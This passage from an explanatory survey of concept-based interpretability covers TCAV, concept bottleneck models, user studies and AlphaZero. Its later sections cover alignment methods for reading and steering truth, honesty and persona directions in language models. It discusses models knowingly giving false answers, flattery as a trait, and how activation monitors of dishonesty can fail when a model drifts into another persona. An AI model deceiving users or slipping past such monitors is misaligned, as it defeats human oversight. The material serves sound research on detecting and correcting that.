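They checked the bound on a ResNet-50 with five methods, including non-negative factorization and an SAE. Just before the final layer, the real output error was about a quarter of the bound, and after the last block of convolutions it was about a tenth. With a non-linear decoder, the corresponding bound for the contributions was 100 to 1,000 times too high, which makes it useless in practice.

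The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the concepts are meaningful, as Kůr and colleagues point out. "Stripes minus grass" belonged to a factorization with no reconstruction error, so it passes perfectly, as does trivially using the original units as the concepts. An SAE with low reconstruction error approximates the network's output well, but showing that its entries mean anything to people requires separate evidence.

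The remaining output error can matter when someone uses the concepts to explain a particular decision. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, object that the network never uses the concepts that a method such as CRAFT extracts, so researchers have to estimate each concept's importance. They also criticize CRAFT for confining each concept to one class, even though a wheel helps to identify many kinds of vehicle.

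Their alternative is an image classifier with an SAE built into it. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so the prediction depends only on the SAE's entries. The other layers are of a special type that makes it possible to split each class score exactly into contributions from the entries, and each entry's activation into contributions from the pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive and that users found the concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. The explanations are exact for this classifier, but the method can't be applied to an ordinary network that is already trained.

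## Have concept explanations helped people find errors, correct models or learn?

People may recognize a concept easily without being able to use it. The 38 people who completed the survey by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues judged only how interpretable the concepts looked. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and picked the best match from five candidates. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed 24 people heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, but these were mock-ups, so the study is about how explanations are presented. Other studies have measured what people achieve with concept explanations.

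### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with a known fault and checked whether explanations exposed it. They added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. In hand x-rays sorted into five age groups, for example, only the pre-puberty pictures had the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other classes switched its prediction to the class that had the cue in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened at most 10% of the time.

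They then ran TCAV with concepts for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. With only these concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. When they also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores revealed the fault. They did not detect the blur even when they tested for it.

This is unsurprising, since TCAV tests only the directions the analyst has chosen. Suppose a layer has one unit for the wrist, one for the finger joints and one for the tag. The gradient of the "pre-puberty" score is (1, 1, 0) in a sound model and (1, 1, 5) in a faulty one:

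| Concept tested | Direction | Sensitivity, sound model | Sensitivity, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Finger joints | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tag | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 5 |

An analyst who tests only anatomy gets the same results for both models, and adding more bones to the list won't help.

ACE doesn't need a list of concepts, because it cuts pictures into segments and clusters them. But when Adebayo and colleagues checked its segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and failed on the stripes and the blur. Those pictures might still be enough to form a cluster of tags, since a segment only has to recur, but the team didn't check the clusters.

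They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
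|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, because among people who weren't warned, TCAV and saliency maps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, which wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

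*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a common measure for all types of explanation, but a good score on such a measure wouldn't show that a person would notice the cue.

TCAV is thus more useful for confirming suspected problems than for finding new ones. Lee and colleagues describe a debugging method by Abid and colleagues that has a similar limit. For a misclassified picture, the method finds a weighted sum of CAVs that corrects the classification when added to the activations before the last layer. This can suggest which concepts caused the mistake, but only from among those the analyst supplied.

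### Concept bottleneck models

The eye specialist who wanted the retinopathy model to give one sign less weight had no simple way to make that change. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that allow a related kind of correction. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept from labelled examples. The rest of the network computes the answer from these units alone:

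*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Here *x* is the picture, *ĉ* is the list of concept scores and *ŷ* is the answer. One can train *f* on the true concept labels, train *g* first and then *f* on its scores, or train both jointly. Joint training minimizes the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. It also predicted the bird attributes with about 3% error, compared with about 9% for linear probes on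 the ordinary network.

A user corrects the model by overwriting a concept score, and *f* recomputes the answer. Suppose *f* adds the score for bone spurs to twice the score for a narrow joint. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 then give a grade of 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls to 1.0. In the x-ray experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

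However, no radiologist took part, since the corrections came from the dataset's labels and their order from an analysis of held-out data. In a joint model trained with a λ of only 0.01, replacing all the scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score may contain information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model scored each digit on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used the scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model using only those concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

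The extra accuracy came from small differences between the scores, which the second part of the network learned to use. A 9 might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 0 only 0.001, because the score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between fours and other digits. Joint training did not cause this, since Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept scores first, without reference to the task. A large weight on "is a 4" in such a model doesn't mean that fours matter to the answer.

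Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to near 50% on data designed so that the concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a good deal of information about the digits.

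Later work measures leakage and tries to reduce it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores leakage of information about the answer separately from leakage between concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes leakage about the answer during training and reports that leakage between concepts falls as well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the model, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage. The design proposed in that paper showed no sign of leakage, while a type of model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

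*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because the list of concepts is usually incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck model identified 48% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73% and predicted the attributes about equally well. It also remained correctable because it was also trained to answer well when all the concept scores were replaced with the true values. On average, its five largest weights for each species included 4.3 of the strict model's top five, compared with 4.5 shared by two strict models with different random starts.

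This is a good argument for allowing leakage when accuracy matters most. It is less convincing for audits, where someone needs to know that nothing outside the listed concepts affected the answer. The strict model is less accurate but comes closer to meeting that need.

Correcting only some of the concepts, as a busy user would, can also make a prediction worse. In the arthritis example, suppose the true values are 0 for spurs and 1 for a narrow joint, and the model's scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The two errors cancel, so the grade is correct at 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. Correcting only the spurs score lowers the grade to 1.2, and correcting both scores restores it to 2.

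In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting only some concepts increases a model's loss. They trained leaky bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra objective and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of cases, the average loss at some point exceeded the loss without any corrections. Penalizing harmful steps during training reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was usually small, with the worst increase in loss averaging 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. These are averages over many pictures, so the harm to the prediction for a single patient or bird could be much greater.

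### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, put concept bottleneck models in front of people. In one study, 104 people each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help and the rest with a model suggesting moves. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues randomly varied the model's quality and what the players saw. Leaving out the groups that also had saliency maps, the players' accuracy was:

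| What the players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and corrections, which they did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and corrections, which they used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw concepts did better than those who saw only the move (*p* = 0.042). This result is encouraging but fragile, because it comes from a one-sided test with about 13 players per group, and a two-sided test would give *p* ≈ 0.08. Making corrections did not significantly improve accuracy. The last row shows a good result for the less accurate model, but players chose whether to correct it, and those who did may have been more attentive anyway.

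In the other study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin pictures with a model that was right on seven of them. Accuracy was 78.6% for those who made corrections and 78.0% for those who didn't. Those who made none agreed with the model 82% of the time, more often than it was right, which suggests they trusted it too much. Where people made corrections, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that corrections helped people calibrate their trust, but people may also have made corrections because they already disagreed with the model.

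The corrections usually made the concept scores more accurate, but they improved the answers of only the less accurate blackjack model. This result is much weaker than that of Koh and colleagues, whose simulated user always knew the true concept values and corrected them in a planned order. Real users corrected two or three concepts they chose themselves, often ones that did not affect the answer.

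Earlier studies reviewed by Furby and colleagues had mixed results. Users who edited the concepts in a document recommendation system improved its accuracy by 20% to 47%. This may be a favourable case, because users know their own interests better than a model does. In another study, people chose which concepts to remove from a model after the data had changed, and their edits worked almost as well as retraining. But concept explanations did poorly in two studies that asked people to discover bias or predict a model's output.

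Asking people to predict a model's output is a good test of whether they understand it. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses this test to compare concept methods, including ACE and CRAFT. Participants study pictures with explanations and the model's answers, then predict the model's answers for new pictures without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds a control group that sees an uninformative saliency map. This group predicted the model's answers less accurately than people who had no explanation.

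### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People might also learn from a network that is better than they are at a task. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts emerged in its activations during training.

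Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. According to the 2023 preprint, the earlier study mostly covered known concepts and did not consider sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a weaker line from the same search. They looked for a direction with few non-zero entries along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the weaker one at every step. If the preferred line gives the activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the weaker line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) qualifies because the preferred line scores 2 and 3 along it, while the weaker line scores 1 and 1.

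Schut and colleagues tested the resulting directions by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept a concept only if this version improved on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these could be reconstructed at least as well from activations on positions from human games as from activations on positions from AlphaZero's own games.

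Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases:

1. They solved about four puzzles per concept without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Nobody named or described the concepts.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

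| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for lesser pieces and still have the better position. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

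Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each change is a whole number of puzzles, the spread across the 13 concepts would make it at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but less certain than the reported standard error implies.

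It is harder to tell whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the second phase may have taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they doubt that such experienced players are easily primed. Their experiment with the weaker AlphaZero gives some reason for caution, because training it on one concept's positions also improved its play on random positions. That experiment used training on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The grandmaster study had no such control group, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

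## How does alignment research read and steer concepts in language models?

Language models give many answers that nobody checks, and some are false even when the model could have given the right one. Alignment researchers therefore began to search the models' activations for directions that track truth or honesty. They also began adding these directions to the activations while a model runs, to change what it writes. The directions resemble CAVs, but researchers get them from different kinds of examples and use them differently.

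### Finding truth without labels

An ordinary CAV for "true" needs labelled true and false statements, which is no help with questions that people can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method for exactly these questions. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people also learns their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn errors the raters can't spot. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

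1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and store the activations.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation vector into a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version.

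Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Neither works alone:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
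| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method answers a question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the third row, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on models such as GPT-J and T5, so their results are now historical. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also depended less on how the question was worded. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4%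 to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should behave this way, but most of the other models were not affected by the wrong answers, so the evidence comes largely from one model.

The weakness of CCS is that any property that exactly one statement in each pair has can bring its loss to zero, whether or not that property is truth. One such property is that most people would agree with the statement. This matches truth on easy questions but not on common misconceptions, which are among the cases the method is for. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar objection. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, which it may not be.

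### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a more general recipe and applied it to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and memorized text, among other things. It has three steps:

1. **Stimulus.** For a concept such as truthfulness, they show the model various texts and ask how much of the concept each contains. For a process such as lying, they give the model the same task under two prompts, one asking for the behaviour and one not.
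2. **Collection.** For a concept, they store the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. For a process, they store them at every token of the response, because the model has to keep lying throughout.
3. **Linear model.** They usually pair up the activations, take the differences and compute the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They call it a reading vector. A difference in means or a linear probe would also fit the recipe.

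The third step needs an adjustment because principal component analysis measures variation around the average. If every difference were (1, 0), there would be no variation. For processes, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. The differences then alternate between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they vary only along the first axis, which is the correct direction.

The method typically needs only 5 to 128 examples and computes the direction without labels. But a principal component is the direction of greatest variation, so if the paired texts differ more in length than in honesty, the reading vector will mostly measure length. Zou and colleagues report that pairs work best when they differ only in the concept.

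Zou and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard procedure, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat chose correctly 29.9% of the time. Using reading vectors derived from three different sets of examples raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%. They conclude that the model often knowingly gives answers that depart from its internal concept of truth, and call this dishonesty.

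The results don't fully support that conclusion. When the team asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was, it got 59.2% right, which closes most of the gap without using any activations. The standard procedure seems to partly measure how common a sentence is. The reading vectors also relied on some labels, because the team used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the direction.

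Zou and colleagues explain more clearly than many what evidence is needed to show that a direction represents a concept. Correlation shows that the direction tracks the concept, which is what presence means for probes. Manipulation means adding or suppressing the direction and observing the output. Termination means removing it to see whether the model gets worse, as Elazar and colleagues did in *Amnesic Probing*, and recovery means putting it back to see whether the ability returns. Most of Zou and colleagues' own experiments test correlation or manipulation.

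They also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one states what it believes, which may be wrong. A direction trained on labelled facts could therefore miss an honest mistake if it tracks honesty, or a lie that happens to be true if it tracks truthfulness.

### Is there a direction for truth?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used much simpler statements, including ones like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", comparisons of numbers, and translations of Spanish words, along with negated versions. Because the statements are so simple, ignorance is unlikely to explain a model's failure to separate true from false.

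They first looked for where the LLaMA-2 models process the truth of a statement. They ran a prompt that ended with a claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto and copied its activations into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying had a strong effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. They studied the activations at the end of the statement, mainly those at the full stop.

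Within each set of statements, true and false ones separated clearly along a direction, but the directions often differed between sets. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. A two-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0), and a close association between the two names in a statement lies along (0, 1). Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

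| Statements | True minus false, truth | True minus false, association | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" and similar | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| "Paris is not in Spain" and similar | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Both sets together | +1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

The first two directions are perpendicular, and only the mixture gives the correct one. Marks and Tegmark propose this kind of explanation, and their probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites. Larger models also gave more general directions. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", was over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

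A truth probe might merely detect plausible text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements are also likely, but did worse than guessing on some sets where likely statements tend to be false. The truth probes must therefore use something besides plausibility.

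The next question was whether the model uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Their measure is the change caused by the intervention divided by the normal gap between true and false statements. If the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, and the intervention raises the former to 0.2, the effect is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. They got these results on the Spanish translations:

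| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two methods classified the statements about equally well, but the difference in means changed the answers far more in the smaller model. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's direction may differ from the concept's direction because it also cancels unrelated variation. The advantage was less consistent in the larger model.

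In the last row, a direction taken from text with no facts in it made the model label false statements "true" almost as effectively as the truth directions did. This may be because plausibility and truth go together in these translations, though Marks and Tegmark list it as an open question. Either way, a direction can control a model's answer about truth without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

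Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one reason why a model might form a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In their training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text predicts the next words better. Their one-layer model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. They found signs of the same pattern in full-sized pretrained models. On this account, the direction represents whether the text so far is reliable, which helps predict text but isn't quite the same as a belief.

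### Adding a direction while the model runs

Marks and Tegmark changed activations to test a direction. Steering does the same thing to get different behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a particularly simple method, activation addition. It needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Pad the two prompts to the same number of tokens and run each through the model.
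2. At a chosen layer, subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".
3. Multiply the difference by a strength *c*, usually below 15.
4. Run the user's prompt, add the result to its activations at that layer, and let the model continue.

The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when it wasn't steered, and with a declaration of love when steered with the love vector. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, mention wedding-related words in over 90% of its texts when applied at the best layer, compared with about 2% normally. It also improved the model's predictions on real sentences about weddings and had little effect on its predictions for other sentences.

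Because the vector comes from a single pair of prompts, it contains everything that differs between them, including accidental differences in wording or length that would average out over thousands of examples. Steering also had modest effects on more practical measures. In a later revision of the paper, it lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for the model OPT, with some loss of fluency, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3.

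Besides adding a fixed vector, Zou and colleagues tried removing the component along a direction, and conditionally pushing each activation further towards whichever side it is already on. They got stronger effects by running every input under two opposite prompts and using the difference between the resulting activations as the vector. This tailors the vector to the input but requires extra computation for each answer.

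Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered towards truthful answers and took more care over where to intervene. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the *K* most accurate heads and shifted the output of each by

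α σ *θ*

where *θ* is the direction for truthful answers in that head, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the head's output moves by 3. They settled on 48 heads and repeated the shift for every token the model wrote.

They also compared ways of choosing *θ*, each at the strength that worked best for it. The main score counts answers that are both true and informative, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment".

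| Direction | Strength α | True and informative | Change in predictions on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

(The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same.)

These results are for a small model from early 2023, so we can't infer much about current systems from the percentages, but the ranking is more interesting. Random directions of the same kind had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The difference in means was clearly best, as in the work of Marks and Tegmark, but it also changed the model's other predictions the most. Part of its advantage may be that the model tolerates a stronger push along it.

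The gains partly carried over to other question sets, including a rise from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, steering doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. But when Li and colleagues gave each method only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, steering did worse than putting solved examples in the prompt, scoring 43.5% compared with 49.5%. Combining the two methods raised the score to 51.4%.

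### A derivative and a finite step

TCAV and steering start from the same operation. If *f*(*x*) is the activation vector, *v* the concept direction and *h* the rest of the network, both ask what happens to *h*(*f*(*x*) + *tv*) as *t* grows from zero. TCAV takes the derivative at *t* = 0, which is the sensitivity *S*. Steering sets *t* to some larger value α. The two are related by

*h*(*f*(*x*) + α*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*)) = ∫₀^α ∇*h*(*f*(*x*) + *tv*) · *v* d*t*

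The right-hand side adds up the sensitivities at every point along the steering path. If the sensitivity stays constant, the effect of steering is α*S*, and TCAV predicts it exactly.

In the earlier TCAV example, the gradient for a zebra picture was (2, −1) and the CAV for stripes was (0.6, 0.8), so *S* was 0.4. A step of 4 should then raise the zebra score by 1.6. To see what could go wrong, suppose the picture's activations are (1, 2) and the rest of the network computes

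zebra score = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ − 3 max(0, *a*₂ − 4)

The last term is a ReLU in a later layer. It is zero for this picture, so the gradient is (2, −1), as before.

| Step | Activations | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.006, 2.008) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | (1.6, 2.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | (2.5, 4) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (2.8, 4.4) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (3.4, 5.2) | 1.6 | −2.0 |

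The prediction is perfect until the second unit reaches 4, when the ReLU switches on and the sensitivity drops from 0.4 to −2.0. TCAV counts this picture as one where stripes raise the zebra score. A slight increase in stripes does raise the score, but steering by 4 lowers it. Li and colleagues saw a similar curve in LLaMA-7B, where the score for true and informative answers rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger.

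A derivative can also underestimate the effect of steering, especially on probabilities. Suppose steering by *m* changes the log-odds of a behaviour to 2*m* − 4. The behaviour's probability is 1.8% without steering, and extrapolating from the slope there gives 16% at *m* = 4. The real value is 98%, because probabilities follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. TCAV avoids this problem by using the class score before the softmax.

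Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured such curves in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and steered it with a difference in means. The probability of answering in character changed roughly linearly for strengths between −1 and 1, then levelled off in an S-shape further out. At much larger strengths the pattern broke down. They suggest this is because such activations lie outside the region the model normally occupies, so training didn't determine how later layers respond to them. Examples in the prompt shifted the same curve, and a formula that added the two influences in log-odds predicted the model's behaviour on held-out strengths with a correlation of 0.98. Some other models, such as phi-4-mini, didn't respond clearly to steering.

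Unlike an image classifier, a language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small change early on can alter the rest of the text. The derivative of a single score doesn't capture this effect. Steering is also harder to evaluate in a language model, because someone has to judge the generated text.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to read and steer character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. The main novelty is that another language model prepares the examples. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a person defines the trait, and a language model turns the definition into pairs of opposite instructions and a set of questions. The model under study answers each question under both instructions in each pair. The persona vector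 is the average activation over the answers with the trait minus the average over the answers without it. Robertson and colleagues used 5 pairs of instructions and 100 questions, which gives 500 differences for each layer.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses of a trait's vector. Subtracting the vector from a model's activations suppresses the trait, such as one that appeared by accident during further training. Measuring the activations along the vector monitors the trait without changing the model. Later researchers have combined vectors for several personality traits by adding them.

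With persona vectors included, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of the examples | How it finds the direction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with TCAV | Labelled concept examples and random ones | Linear classifier, or difference in means | Derivative of a class score |
| CCS | Unlabelled questions, answered both ways | Probe trained for consistency and confidence | Reading |
| Representation engineering | Prompts designed to bring out the concept, usually unlabelled | First principal component of paired differences | Reading and steering |
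| Truth directions | Labelled true and false statements | Difference in means | Reading, with steering as a test |
| Activation addition | One pair of opposite prompts | One activation minus the other | Steering |
| Inference-time intervention | Labelled answers to questions | Difference in means in the heads where probes work best | Steering |
| Persona vectors | The model's own answers under opposite instructions | Difference in means | Reading and steering |
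| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled text, with labels added afterwards | Sparse reconstruction of the activations | Reading and steering |

Averaging 500 difference vectors gives a good steering vector only if they point in similar directions. If half of them are (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Robertson and colleagues found that for some traits, the differences point in similar directions within one question but change direction systematically between questions. These traits took longer to steer successfully (correlation 0.44), and their best scores were lower (correlation −0.46).

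They also argue that many reported failures of steering come from poor settings. For some traits, a wide range of layers and strengths worked. For others, only a narrow range did, which an experiment with one fixed layer and strength would easily miss. The best layers tended to be those where the individual differences agreed most at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40%. This can reduce the compute needed to find good settings, but it can't improve steering for a trait whose averaged vector is a bad compromise.

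### Monitoring a model in use

For monitoring, the model runs as usual and a program computes one dot product per token, which adds almost no computation. Anthropic describes research on open-weights models that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction linked to helpful, professional behaviour. Measuring a model's activity along this axis can help show when it drifts from the assistant role into another character.

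Monitoring is most useful in unusual situations, but a direction computed from ordinary examples may fail there. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different personas. The vectors changed substantially with the persona, much as a CAV's meaning depends on the pictures used to compute it. The accuracy of the probes and the effects of steering also changed substantially. A monitor trained on a model's default behaviour may therefore become less accurate when the model starts to behave differently.

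Most of the studies above report accuracy on a balanced test set, which is a poor guide to how a probe would do in practice when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and 1% of all answers are dishonest. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 95 dishonest ones and 495 honest ones, so about five out of six alarms are false. Such a probe can still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine with a slower, more careful check.

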